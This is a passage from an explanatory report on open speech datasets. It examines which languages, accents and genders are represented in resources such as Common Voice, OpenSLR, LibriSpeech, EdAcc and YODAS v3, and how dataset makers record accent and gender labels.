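| Meadow Mari (version 25) | 301 | 281 | 93% |
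| Marathi (version 25) | 27.7 | 18.9 | 68% |

Catalan has 1.7 times as many recorded hours as Spanish but 5.7 times as many validated hours. Unvalidated recordings still come with the sentence the volunteer was supposed to read, so developers can use them if they accept that some will be wrong.

### Were there really no African languages?

*Inclusivity of AI Speech in Healthcare*, the survey of datasets from 2015 to 2024, reports 26 European languages and "no native African languages", only African-accented English in EdAcc. The finding about African languages is correct for the datasets in the survey's table but wrong for open speech data as a whole, because the search missed the datasets that include them.

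Two OpenSLR entries cover seven African languages. One has recordings in Amharic, Swahili and Wolof from ALFFA, a project on speech technology for African languages. The other has speech synthesis data for South Africa in Afrikaans, Sesotho, Setswana and isiXhosa.

Common Voice had far more speech, with 2,383 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and 719 hours of Swahili by April 2022. Kinyarwanda had more hours than Catalan at the time. Kinyarwanda and Swahili were among only nine languages in the dataset that had reached 500 hours, and together they made up about 15% of its roughly 20,000 hours.

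Most African languages had nothing comparable. In a review of research on speech recognition for African languages, Bello, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2025) write that the continent has more than 2,000 languages and that they are badly under-represented. Common Voice includes so few languages in total that more than 1,700 African languages must be missing from it.

Some widely spoken languages have very little recorded speech, judging by file sizes. The English download for version 25 is 87.84 GB for 3,766 hours, or about 23 MB per hour. Mozilla Data Collective lists the Zulu download for version 24 at 7.57 MB, which at the same rate would be about 20 minutes of speech for the most common home language in South Africa. It lists 34 MB for Afrikaans and 58 MB for Amharic, or roughly an hour and a half and two and a half hours. Abkhaz, a small language of the Caucasus, has 1.84 GB, or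 nearly 80 hours. These hours are estimates because recordings compress differently, but compression can't explain gaps this large.

A list of languages gives Zulu and Kinyarwanda one entry each, however many hours each has. A developer in Durban would find Zulu listed but almost nothing to train on, so the survey's "none" and a simple count of African languages would both be misleading.

### Indigenous languages

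The decade survey also found no Indigenous languages from any region, and named Navajo and Māori as examples of missing languages. This, too, is partly a result of where it searched. OpenSLR has speech in Iban, an Indigenous language of Borneo. According to Neowin's *Nvidia and Mozilla release the latest version of the Common Voice Dataset*, an early release of Common Voice, with 13,000 hours in 76 languages, added Guarani, which is widely spoken in Paraguay.

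Still, the survey was right that there was very little. Many of the Indigenous languages in Common Voice were added after the period the survey covers. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla expands volunteer led push for inclusive AI in Taiwanese Indigenous languages* describes the launch, in early 2025, of 60 hours of speech in eight languages of Taiwan, including Atayal, Bunun and Paiwan, an average of seven and a half hours each. Version 23 had Ambo-Pasco Quechua, from Peru, which Mozilla Data Collective lists as a 190 MB download, and version 24 had 204 MB of Copainalá Zoque, from Mexico. The same conversion from file size gives eight or nine hours for each.

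Zoque, a language of southern Mexico with few speakers, probably has over 20 times as much speech in Common Voice as Zulu. Its total is still only eight hours, about 0.2% of Catalan's, though that much may be a useful start for a language with no recordings.

Australia remains the clearest gap. The announcements of new Common Voice languages from 2022 to 2026 mention no Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander language, although they name only some of the languages in the dataset. Many languages in Australia and the Americas have too few speakers for a target of thousands of hours to make much sense.

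### What changed by 2026

Common Voice was still adding major languages in 2026. Version 26, released in June, added Khmer, the national language of Cambodia; Afaan Oromo, one of the largest languages of Ethiopia; and two smaller languages, Abaza and Khakas. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* reports 598 new hours of scripted speech in that version. About a quarter of all scripted recordings were awaiting validation.

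The same release expanded a separate collection in which people speak freely instead of reading. It gained Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Lango (from Uganda) and Shimaore (from Mayotte), among others, but only 28.7 hours in total. Version 24 came with DhoNam, a separate corpus of Dholuo, one of Kenya's major languages. The African Next Voices project, also outside the main dataset, has recorded thousands of hours in languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

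The largest additions come from the web. YODAS v3, published in September 2026, has 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio in 147 languages. Chen and colleagues estimate that almost all open speech datasets combined had a little over a million hours in late 2024. Unsupervised People's Speech, which has 740,000 hours in 89 languages and no transcripts, then helped bring the total to about two million.

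YODAS v3 also looks far more balanced than its predecessors. Chen and colleagues searched for videos using terms from the Wikipedia edition in each language, whereas the earlier version used one shared list that favoured English. English accounts for less than 2% of the dataset, and 73 languages have over 5,000 hours each. If the labels are right, this is a bigger change in the distribution of languages than any between 2015 and 2024.

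Some of the language labels are doubtful. Arabic and Welsh have the most hours, with about 25,000 each. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and Welsh has under a million, so the two groups are very unlikely to have uploaded equal amounts of freely licensed video. Chen and colleagues relied on the locale that YouTube gives for each video rather than identifying the language from the audio, which would have been expensive at this scale. Until somebody listens to a sample, the 25,000 Welsh hours are best read as video that YouTube associates with Welsh.

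Human transcripts have become scarcer as well. Only 3.7% of YODAS v3 has subtitles supplied by uploaders, or about 41,000 hours, less than half as much as in the original YODAS. Chen and colleagues suggest that people no longer bother to write subtitles because the automatic ones have improved. Their experiments support the idea that automatic subtitles are now good enough for training. They trained recognisers for English, German, French, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Vietnamese and tested them on Common Voice. In six of the seven languages, the best recogniser was trained with the subtitles that matched the audio least well left in. These results give little evidence of how good the subtitles are in Welsh or the other smaller languages that YODAS v3 appears to cover well.

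## How is accent recorded, and which accents dominate?

Accent is harder to label than language because there is no agreed list of accents and there are no clear boundaries between them. Dataset makers have sorted speakers by country, region, the speakers' own descriptions and what software detects. The same person can get a different label under each method, especially if they have moved.

Folake, a hypothetical speaker, grew up in Lagos speaking Yoruba and English, moved to Glasgow at 20 and has lived there for 15 years. Her English has features from both cities, so she is a useful test case for each scheme.

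### Country of origin

In *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe a competition dataset (AESRC2020) with 180 hours of read English from ten countries: the UK, the US, Canada, India, China, Japan, Korea, Russia, Portugal and Spain. They assume that all the speech from one country has one accent. The training portion has 20 hours from each of eight countries. The organisers kept the speech from Canada and Spain for the test, to see how well recognisers worked on accents missing from the training data.

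Equal hours per country make it easier to compare countries, but the single label for India covers both a Hindi speaker from Delhi and a Tamil speaker from Chennai. If Folake had recorded in Glasgow and the organisers had accepted her as a native speaker, she would have counted as British. She could not have taken part from Lagos, because the dataset includes no African countries.

VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, includes 29 hours of non-native English from 364 speakers. Facebook's *Dataset Card for Voxpopuli* lists 15 accents, from German and Dutch, with about three and a half hours each, down to Slovene, with 15 minutes from seven people. The card's section on how the labels were assigned is blank. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues report that VoxPopuli's makers assigned accents by country of origin, and Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) write in *VoxPopuli* that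 they took speaker information from the Parliament's website. But country of origin does not always indicate a speaker's first language, since a Belgian member's may be Dutch, French or German, and a Spanish member's may be Catalan.

The 15 accents in VoxPopuli match the 15 languages besides English for which it has transcripts. Greek, Portuguese and Swedish accents are therefore missing, although the European Parliament has members from Greece, Portugal and Sweden.

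*ASR4REAL* (2021) labels accents in the same speeches by a different rule. It selects members who speak exactly one language besides English and assumes that language is their mother tongue, which gives 23 accents. The rule works better for Belgians, but an Irish member who learned French at school would be labelled as having a French accent. If Folake were a member, she would be labelled a non-native speaker with a Yoruba accent, even though she has spoken English since childhood.

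### Broad region

Mandarin datasets often divide speakers into north and south. The table uses the speaker counts in *AISHELL-2* (2018) and *AISHELL-3* (2020).

| Dataset | Speakers | Northern | Southern | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-2 | 1,991 | 1,293 (65%) | 678 (34%) | 20 (1%) |
| AISHELL-3 | 218 | 165 (76%) | 51 (23%) | 2 (1%) |

*A New Approach to Accent Recognition and Conversion for Mandarin Chinese* (2020) criticises this division into "northern" and "southern" accents. People in Shanghai also speak Wu and many in Guangdong also speak Cantonese, so the two groups' Mandarin sounds quite different, yet both are labelled "southern". Beijing is labelled "northern", although the paper describes its accent as close to Shanghai's in many ways. It recommends labelling accents by province, as another Mandarin dataset, MAGICDATA, does.

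*DiDiSpeech* (2020) draws its speakers about equally from north and south of the line formed by the Qinling mountains and the Huaihe River, but all 6,000 have "no or slight accent". So although a southern label is good evidence of where a speaker comes from, it is weak evidence of how they sound.

A British version of this scheme would probably put Folake in "north" with people from Newcastle, or in "other".

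### The speaker's own words

Common Voice contributors could originally describe their accent only by choosing from a list. The list had no West African option, and the geographically nearest one was "Southern African (South Africa, Zimbabwe, Namibia)", which has the code "african" in the data. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) mentions that Common Voice has a single "African" accent. Anyone who sees only the code could easily mistake speech from three southern countries for a sample of the whole continent.

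*Common Voice and Accent Choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023) dates Common Voice's free-text accent field to mid-2022. In its announcement, Common Voice invited contributors to choose from the list or describe as many accents as they liked, explaining that an accent can depend on where people have lived and which other languages they speak.

Folake can now write "Nigerian with a bit of Glasgow", which is more accurate than anything on the list. But other Nigerians may write "Lagos", "Naija" or "West African", and a search for "Nigerian" would miss those entries. For Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice v24 English*, a subset of Australian speech, the compilers had to assess the Australian-related entries before filtering the recordings.

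### What speakers write about their accents

Reid and Williams studied how people describe their accents when they don't have to choose from a list. They started with about 1.6 million validated recordings from version 11 of Common Voice English. They kept one row per speaker and removed speakers who had given no accent, which left 14,822 entries.

Next, they merged entries that meant the same thing, including about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and split entries that contained several descriptions. "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" became "Indian", "Received Pronunciation" (a high-status accent of England) and "tinge". Folake's entry would become "Nigerian", "Glasgow" and "a bit".

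This produced 164 distinct accents, 16 from Mozilla's list and 148 in speakers' own words. Reid and Williams then sorted them into categories:

| Type of description | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region within a country | 44 | Midwestern United States |
| Country | 42 | German, Polish |
| Region larger than a country | 15 | European, Slavic |
| City | 10 | London, New York |
| Other place | 1 | |
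| First or other language | 13 | non-native speaker |
| Register (style for a social setting) | 12 | academic, educated |
| Strength | 10 | mild, little bit |
| Voice quality | 7 | sultry, sassy |
| Named accent | 6 | Kiwi |
| Detail of pronunciation | 5 | heavy consonants |
| Mixed or variable | 4 | mix of accents |
| Uncertainty or physical change | 2 | |

The numbers add up to 171 because seven accents had more than one description. "Kiwi", for instance, is both a named accent and a reference to a country.

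Of the 164 distinct accent descriptions, 112 (68%) name places. There are no more distinct labels for countries than for regions within them, but Reid and Williams counted each description once, so one person's "sassy" counts as much as "United States English". Far more speakers use national labels than regional ones. Twelve of the 16 options on Mozilla's list are countries, and thousands of people chose the most popular ones. "Midwestern United States", a frequent answer in the free-text field, came from only 17 speakers.

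Some speakers avoided naming a country. Six wrote "European", six "Slavic" and five "Eastern European", and few of them added a nationality. Reid and Williams suggest that history and current conflicts may make people reluctant to identify with one nation, though with so few speakers this is only a possibility.

They acknowledge that the list probably influenced what people wrote in the free-text field, and that nobody checks whether the descriptions are accurate. In *Common Voice and accent choice*, a post on Mozilla's forum, Reid later announced a revised study that uses version 13 and adds Swahili. The abstract again describes accent labels in datasets as "predominantly, nationally bound".

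In a comparison of 12 open datasets, five had no accent information, including LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM and Multilingual LibriSpeech. The other seven mostly gave places, ranging from a country in VoxCeleb to a city of residence in the Corpus of Regional African American Language. None used a standard code such as en-AU for Australian English, so combining their labels takes manual work. A shared code would make that easier, but it would still put all Australian speakers in one group.

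### Self-descriptions edited by a linguist

In *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) also recorded accents in the speakers' own words, but collected much more background information. Their dataset, EdAcc, contains almost 40 hours of video calls between people who already knew each other. It includes more than 40 self-reported accents and speakers of 51 first languages. They recorded conversations because reading aloud can mask an accent, and chose friends because people speak more naturally with someone they know.

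Speakers described their accent and also answered questions about:

- languages they learned before the age of five, and any later ones
- when they started learning English
- which language they mostly use at work, with friends and with family
- places where they have lived for more than three years
- their age, gender, ethnic background and education

A linguist then standardized the accent descriptions for the analysis. "Scottish (Fife)" became "Scottish English", and "American accent" became "US English". When someone had written something like "fluent", the linguist used their other answers to choose a local label. Sanabria and colleagues stress that these labels are not definitive, because accent is partly a matter of identity.

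The public release contains only the original descriptions, so other researchers have to group them again. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* sorts the second-language speakers into 35 accents by hand. Another team could reasonably arrive at 20 or 50, which would make the two teams' results by accent hard to compare.

Folake would probably be labelled "Nigerian English", which omits Glasgow, just as the Fife speaker's label omitted Fife. But this scheme would still preserve more about her than any of the others here, because her questionnaire would list Yoruba, Lagos and 15 years in Scotland. A researcher interested in Nigerians in Scotland could therefore find her.

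The main disadvantage is cost. Each participant received £10 for every 15 minutes of conversation, so an hour of recording with two speakers cost £80 before transcription. At that rate, paying speakers for a collection as large as Common Voice English would cost about £300,000.

### Recruiting by region

Dataset makers can also choose the accents first and then look for people who have them. For *Open-source Multi-speaker Corpora of the English Accents in the British Isles*, Demirşahin, Kjartansson and colleagues (2020) recorded 120 volunteers who identified as native speakers of one of six varieties. The dataset is number 83 on OpenSLR and is often called SLR83. Most volunteers were Google employees in London, who reported in a survey where they had grown up. The researchers grouped these places into regions, and the volunteers reviewed the groupings. Another 19 people recorded in Cardiff.

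The scripts were unusually well suited to revealing accents because they contained about 1,200 words chosen to show known differences in pronunciation, such as whether "bath" and "trap" share a vowel. Every speaker's script also included the same 50 lines, so that users could separate a regional accent from one person's habits.

| Region | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 28 | 29 | 57 |
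| Northern England | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Wales | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Scotland | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Midlands | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ireland | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Southern England supplied nearly half the speakers in Demirşahin and colleagues' corpus, while all of Ireland supplied three men and 43 minutes of speech. Recording where someone grew up also leaves out later moves. The Scottish speakers had mostly taken jobs in London, and their accents may have changed there. The researchers regret not collecting a broader social profile of each speaker, which would have helped users place individual accents.

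This dataset includes only speakers who grew up in one of six regions. A companion set covers Nigerian English and uses many of the same lines.

### A classifier's guess

Software can assign accents to unlabeled recordings. In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained accent classifiers on 11 public datasets whose labels did not match. They merged the labels into 16 categories, some based on geography, such as Scottish and South Asia, and others on the language family of the speaker's first language, such as Slavic. They rejected nationality as a category because listeners cannot reliably infer it from speech, particularly when the speaker is multilingual or has migrated.

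Feng and colleagues grouped African accents from outside South Africa under "Other", together with those of Finnish speakers. They explain that existing datasets have too little of this speech to classify it reliably, even though their sources included a Nigerian English dataset. The shortage in old datasets therefore limits a tool for labelling new ones. The tool would probably label Folake's accent "Other", or "Scottish" if it responded more to the Glasgow features.

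A coarser version has only three categories: North America, the British Isles, and everything else. *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses it to measure accents in synthetic speech. The paper describes the third category as English with "other language backgrounds", but Feng and colleagues also put Oceania in it, so it includes native English speakers from Australia.

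Classifiers also mislabel accents they are trained to identify. In the AESRC2020 competition, 25 teams tried to identify eight accents. The best system was right 83.6% of the time and the organisers' baseline 64.9%. Shi and colleagues found that systems tended to learn the voices of individual speakers instead of their accents, so accuracy varied greatly among people with the same accent. When this happens, a classifier can mislabel nearly everything a particular person says. Newer classifiers may be more accurate on average, but that would not necessarily solve this problem.

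### LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other"

LibriSpeech sorts readers by a recogniser's error rate, not by accent, so its "other" portion would not work well as a collection of unfamiliar accents.

Suppose the dividing line is a word error rate (WER) of 14%, and consider four invented readers:

| Reader's accent | Recording | WER | Portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern US | Good microphone | 6% | Clean |
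| Scottish | Good microphone | 11% | Clean |
| Midwestern US | Noisy room | 19% | Other |
| Nigerian | Good microphone | 18% | Other |

Each portion has one reader from the Midwest and one from elsewhere. Comparing "clean" with "other" would mix the effects of accent and noise, and could not separate Scottish from Nigerian English. Whether Folake's recordings were placed in "clean" or "other" might depend on the quality of her microphone.

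The split also depends on the recogniser that produced it. If its training data had included more Scottish speech, some Scottish readers would have moved from "other" to "clean". LibriSpeech assigns the readers whose speech the recogniser transcribed with the most errors to "other", so a higher error rate there is largely a result of the sorting, not independent evidence that recognisers struggle with accents.

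### Everyone has an accent

These schemes tend to imply that only certain people have an accent. In VoxPopuli, the accent field contains a code such as "en_lt" for Lithuanian-accented English, or "None" when no code applies, though "not recorded" would be more accurate.

*Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) argues that researchers should abandon the idea that some people have no accent. Linguists count the standard pronunciation as an accent too. When people say someone has no accent, they usually mean that the person speaks with the accent they take for granted, which differs from place to place.

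Markl and Lai reviewed papers from Interspeech, a leading speech technology conference, published from 2004 to 2022. Of the 94 that matched a search for "accented", 66 were about variation between speakers (the others were mostly about emphasis on syllables). Only 12 of the 66 named the accent in the title. Many used broader terms such as "foreign accent", though second-language speakers' accents vary with their first language, when and where they learned English, and individual habit. In 15 papers, listeners rated how accented a speaker sounded, usually on a scale that started at "no accent".

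Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, found similar assumptions in speech recognition research. They add that papers treat accent as a property of the speaker alone, although how strong an accent seems also depends on the listener.

If only unusual accents need a label, a blank accent field seems to indicate a standard accent. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* assumes that some of its unlabelled speech is mainly in common native accents. This may be roughly true, but nobody can check it from those recordings.

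Markl and Lai recommend naming varieties precisely and describing the speakers, though complete precision would put every speaker in a separate group. Sanabria and colleagues found accents difficult to assign but still considered groups necessary for finding problems with speech recognisers and balancing a dataset.

The number of speakers per group limits how fine the categories can be. If individual error rates typically differ from their group's average by ten percentage points, an average over the five Midlands speakers in the British Isles dataset would typically be off by about 4.5 points, compared with 1.3 for the 57 southern speakers. Dividing the Midlands into Birmingham, Nottingham and Stoke would make the results nearly meaningless. Broad categories also let researchers compare systems on the same groups. Del Rio et al. note that a lack of common test sets makes similar approaches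 to accented speech hard to compare.

The 156 speakers in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) reported their own accents, in-house reviewers checked these reports, and each speaker was placed in one accent group. According to the paper, accents vary within the groups, and the results should be read as applying to the people recorded, not to everyone with that accent.

Dataset makers can avoid much of the conflict by collecting detailed information and grouping it later. A researcher can easily combine speakers labelled "Fife" and "Glasgow" into a Scottish group, but cannot separate them if the file labels them all "Scottish". The case for coarse categories is strong for reporting results but much weaker for recording facts about speakers.

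### Accents in Common Voice English

Version 25 of Common Voice English, released in March 2026, contains about 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers. Mozilla Data Collective gives the following numbers for each accent. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

| Accent | Speakers | Share of all speakers | Clips | Share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,918 | 10.9% | 572,552 | 22.2% |
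| England | 3,419 | 3.4% | 203,338 | 7.9% |
| India and South Asia | 3,011 | 3.0% | 152,535 | 5.9% |
| Canada | 1,214 | 1.2% | 98,459 | 3.8% |
| Australia | 941 | 0.9% | 69,328 | 2.7% |
| Southern Africa | 429 | 0.4% | 60,057 | 2.3% |
| Scotland | 267 | 0.3% | 68,091 | 2.6% |
| Ireland | 266 | 0.3% | 11,204 | 0.4% |
| New Zealand | 229 | 0.2% | 20,763 | 0.8% |
| Philippines | 207 | 0.2% | 7,492 | 0.3% |
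| Hong Kong | 190 | 0.2% | 7,004 | 0.3% |
| Malaysia | 154 | 0.2% | 4,235 | 0.2% |
| Wales | 119 | 0.1% | 3,032 | 0.1% |
| Singapore | 110 | 0.1% | 4,712 | 0.2% |
| West Indies and Bermuda | 74 | 0.1% | 1,161 | <0.1% |
| South Atlantic | 9 | <0.1% | 332 | <0.1% |
| Other | 1,651 | 1.7% | 199,478 | 7.7% |
| No accent listed | about 76,500 | 77% | about 1,090,600 | 42% |

The last row is approximate. Speakers can give several accents, so the table may count some people twice. The datasheet also doesn't state whether "Other" includes all the free-text descriptions.

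Among speakers with a listed accent, 47% have a US accent and 15% an England accent. Together they make up 62% of these speakers but only 52% of the clips, partly because some smaller groups recorded more per person. Scottish speakers average 255 clips each, compared with 52 for Americans. Scottish English therefore has nearly as many clips as Australian English, with less than a third as many speakers.

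People without a listed accent make up 77% of the speakers but 42% of the clips, because they average 14 clips each, compared with 64 for everyone else. Many may have recorded a few sentences without creating a profile.

Because some clips have no accent label, the share of US accents in the dataset could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the unlabelled clips were American, to 65%, if all of them were. Both extremes are implausible, but the datasheet has no information that would narrow the range. The 47% figure covers only people who filled in the form, and they may differ from those who didn't.

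### Which accents are scarce

West and East African accents are among the clearest gaps in English speech datasets. Nigeria is one of the largest English-speaking countries in the world, but it has no option on the Common Voice accent list, no recordings in AESRC2020 and no category in Vox-Profile. EdAcc has some Nigerian, Ghanaian and Kenyan speakers, but its 40 hours also cover dozens of other accents.

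Common Voice has an option for Caribbean English but only 1,161 clips of it, or about 1.7 hours at the dataset's average clip length. Wales has about 4.4 hours, and the United States has nearly 840. Accents within the United States are hard to find because the list has a single American option, so African American speakers who chose it cannot be distinguished from everyone else who did. The Corpus of Regional African American Language covers African American speech separately, and *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* gives it its own group.

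There are many second-language accents, and most have very little data. Common Voice's accent list has no German, French, Arabic or mainland Chinese option, so speakers with these accents have to choose "Other", write their own description or leave the field blank. EdAcc has 19 hours of speech from 35 second-language groups, an average of about 33 minutes each. In the Speech Accent Archive, everybody reads the same short text. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* uses a version of the archive with 200 accents, 132 of which have fewer than five recordings.

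In the Mandarin datasets AISHELL-2 and AISHELL-3, southern accents are in the minority, and only 22 speakers across both datasets have accents outside the north-south division. *Multi-Accent Mandarin Dry-Vocal Singing Dataset* (2025) says the earlier AISHELL-1 has a separate region for Cantonese, Guangxi and Minnan areas. It also says Common Voice has about 1,000 hours of Mandarin from over 40,000 people, but with incomplete regional information.

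Strong regional accents may be rarer still. AISHELL-2 reports only slight variations in accent among its speakers, who were all meant to speak Mandarin, and DiDiSpeech's speakers have a slight accent at most. A developer could therefore train on thousands of southern speakers and still have little heavily accented Mandarin, such as that of some older Cantonese speakers.

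## How is gender recorded, and is it balanced?

Gender is the speaker label that dataset makers publish most often, usually as a choice between female and male. Garnerin and colleagues examined speaker gender in their 2020 survey of OpenSLR, which listed 83 resources in November 2019. After excluding software, word lists, superseded versions and subsets of larger datasets, they split the remaining 53 speech resources by language and dialect into 66 corpora.

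They looked for gender in three places, always in the same order, and recorded the first place where they found it:

| Where they found gender information | Corpora | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata file | 9 | 13.6% |
| The way the data was indexed or organised | 28 | 42.4% |
| Paper only | 5 | 7.6% |
| Nowhere | 24 | 36.4% |

Of the 66 corpora, almost 20% had no information about their speakers. Corpora released after 2017 had more gender information than older ones. Only 13 corpora had a paper describing them, and none of the papers that reported speech recognition results gave separate results for women and men, even where gender labels existed.

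Of the 42 corpora with gender information, 41 gave the number of women and men. Garnerin and colleagues worked out the numbers for seven more by searching for papers or listening to the recordings. They could not use the labels of one Mandarin corpus, so they counted speakers in 47 corpora.

Other dataset makers have guessed gender too. Audiocite.net is a French collection of over 6,600 hours of audiobooks from 130 readers. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) reports that the collection's compilers guessed each reader's gender from the name and listened to the voice when unsure. Names and voices are both unreliable clues. *Beyond the binary* (2024) explains that people who went through a testosterone puberty tend to have longer, thicker vocal cords and lower voices. They include most cisgender men (men who are not transgender), but also some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people.

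### Why equal numbers of speakers are misleading

The 47 corpora have 6,072 speakers, of whom 3,050 are women and 3,022 are men. These totals are nearly equal only because imbalances in the data happen to cancel out. The LibriSpeech row below is the difference between Garnerin and colleagues' totals for found speech with and without that dataset.

| Type of speech | Corpora | Women | Men | Women's share |
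|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 41 | 1,782 | 1,596 | 52.8% |
| Found: LibriSpeech | 1 | 1,201 | 1,283 | 48.3% |
| Found: all others | 4 | 67 | 143 | 31.9% |

(The rows cover 46 corpora, one fewer than the text of the survey gives, but the speakers add up to the full 6,072.)

Elicited speech has 186 more women than men. LibriSpeech has 82 more men than women, and the other found speech has 76 more men. Overall, women outnumber men by 28. If OpenSLR had hosted more broadcasts and recorded talks in 2019, men would have been in the majority.

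The 31.9% is based on only 210 speakers in four small corpora, so the exact figure means little. Garnerin and colleagues also had to leave out TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, because the release they used had no gender labels. Women were a minority in other found speech too. They were a third of the speakers in the French broadcasts that the same researchers studied in 2019. In *RadioTalk* (2019), a collection of talk-radio transcripts, female voices account for 27.8% of the content, and men's turns were 21.9% longer. If the 27.8% refers to turns, as the paper's other shares do, women had about 24% of the talk. The female share was 32.6% among callers and 27.3% among people in the studio.

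Garnerin and colleagues suggest that elicited speech is more balanced because researchers try to recruit similar numbers of women and men. *STT4SG-350* (2023), which contains 343 hours of Swiss German, fits this explanation. Its 316 speakers are 51% women and 49% men.

Common Voice also consists of speech recorded for the dataset, but anyone can contribute, and it is far from balanced. In version 25 of the English dataset, Mozilla Data Collective lists 18,513 speakers as male and 5,531 as female, so women account for 23% of the speakers and 29% of the clips with either label. Recording speech for a dataset therefore doesn't produce balance unless someone controls who takes part.

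### Speakers, utterances and time

Only five of the 66 corpora reported how long women and men spoke. Garnerin and colleagues had planned to compare speech time, but five corpora were too few, so they counted utterances instead, which they could do for 32 corpora.

Women were 51.8% of the speakers in the 32 corpora but recorded only 33.5% of the utterances. Nearly all of that gap comes from three corpora, two of telephone calls and one of Spanish TEDx talks. Men recorded 51,463, 26,567 and 8,376 utterances in these three, or 60% of all male utterances. The other corpora averaged 1,983 utterances by women and 1,942 by men.

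We therefore can't conclude that a typical OpenSLR corpus has twice as much male speech as female. Even in the three unusual corpora, the utterance counts may exaggerate the difference in speaking time. Garnerin and colleagues were surprised by how many utterances these small downloads (between 2.1 and 5.2 GB) contained, which suggests that many of the utterances are very short. The proportion of speech on OpenSLR that came from women in 2019 remains unknown.

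### Are there more women in synthesis datasets?

Garnerin and colleagues also compared corpora by intended use. Women were 63.9% of the speakers in the 10 corpora for speech synthesis (124 women and 70 men), 49.1% in the 12 for speech recognition, and 54.5% in the 25 with no stated purpose.

LibriSpeech supplies nearly half of the speakers in the recognition group. Without them, women's share of the group would be 49.8%, so LibriSpeech does not explain the difference.

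Garnerin and colleagues link the high share of women to voice assistants, which companies often give female voices on the grounds that people find them more helpful or pleasant. They add that, according to other research, users' social identity and cultural stereotypes also affect which voice suits a product. The survey cannot test the link to voice assistants because it has no information on why corpus makers chose their speakers.

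The finding also depends on which synthesis datasets are included. The survey left out LibriTTS, one of the most popular, because it is a subset of LibriSpeech, where women are a slight minority. Synthesis datasets made from found speech take on the gender balance of their source, and more recent ones made from audiobooks can have a much smaller share of women. *ParsVoice* (2025), which drew on 2,231 Persian audiobooks, inferred gender from narrators' names where these were available and counted about 33% of those narrators as female. The 63.9% is therefore best read as a description of ten mostly small corpora from before 2020.

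### How LibriSpeech was balanced

LibriSpeech is the main exception among datasets of found speech. Panayotov and colleagues (2015), quoted by Garnerin and colleagues, say they ensured gender balance both "at the speaker level" and in the amount of data for each gender. Balancing the amount of data matters because LibriVox volunteers can record as much as they like.

The makers therefore aimed for similar amounts of speech from each reader, and discarded some audio from readers who had recorded a lot. Readers average about 24 minutes each, and the hours should be split between women and men nearly as evenly as the readers are. If the 1,201 women average as much as the 1,283 men, they have about 475 of the 982 hours.

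*LIBRISPEECH*, a set of online notes on the 2015 paper, contrasts the dataset with VoxForge, an earlier volunteer collection. VoxForge had about 100 hours of English and major imbalances in gender and in the amount of speech per person.

A dataset's gender balance depends partly on which readers are available, as two datasets built from LibriVox audiobooks show. *A Toolbox for Construction and Analysis of Speech Datasets* (2021) describes RuLS, which has 98.2 hours from 17 Russian books. Its makers did not try to balance gender because most of the 13 available readers were male. LibriSpeech's makers had thousands of English readers to choose from, so they could discard recordings and still have enough.

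Users can check the gender balance of LibriSpeech in its speaker file, *librispeech_speakers.txt*. The gender column is headed "SEX", while the notes above it use "gender" and don't explain who assigned the labels. Gender is the only demographic label in LibriSpeech, which is why *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) uses it for experiments that varied the make-up of the training data.

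### Are 42% or 98% of the Pashto labels missing?

Two analyses of Common Voice Pashto give very different figures for missing gender data, one counting clips and the other speakers. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that 41.97% of clips have no gender label. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026) reports that 98% of speakers did not give their gender.

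Rahman and ur Rehman studied version 23, from September 2025, while Jahani and colleagues studied version 24, from December. Between the two releases, the Pashto data grew from 147 hours to 2,769. The figures from the two analyses alone can't show whether the gap between them comes from the new recordings or from the fact that one counted clips and the other counted speakers.

Version 25, released in March 2026, settles the question because Mozilla Data Collective gives both figures for it:

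| Release | Clips | Speakers | Clips without a gender label | Speakers without a gender label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 23 | 107,781 | 1,483 | Not reported | 98% |
| Version 24 | 2,407,799 | 6,654 | 41.97% | Not reported |
| Version 25 | 4,850,876 | 8,239 | 36.7% | 98.3% |

A few people recorded most of the clips, so the gender balance depends on whether speakers or clips are counted. In version 25, the 275 speakers who identified as female were 3.3% of the speakers but recorded 62.7% of the clips, an average of about 11,000 clips, or 12 hours of speech, each. The 8,101 speakers listed without a gender averaged 220 clips. Jahani and colleagues found the same concentration in version 24, where the Gini coefficient for validated clips across speakers was 0.941.

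The definitions also differ slightly. Both Jahani and colleagues and the version 25 datasheet list people who chose "prefer not to say" separately from those who left the field blank, but the datasheet includes the first group in its total for "gender declared". The difference is too small to matter here because it affects only 2,687 clips from six speakers.

The speaker counts in the version 25 table add up to 8,418, 179 more than the number of speakers. Some people must appear in more than one row, perhaps because they recorded a few clips before filling in their profile. The 98.3% would then include people who gave their gender later. At most 317 people appear in the rows with an answer, so at least 96.2% of speakers never gave one.

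Common Voice also accepts recordings from people who are not logged in. In the forum thread *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, a user proposed inferring gender from the audio instead of relying on what contributors disclose. Someone replied that people who are not logged in disclose nothing about themselves, and stressed that contributors can choose how much to disclose.

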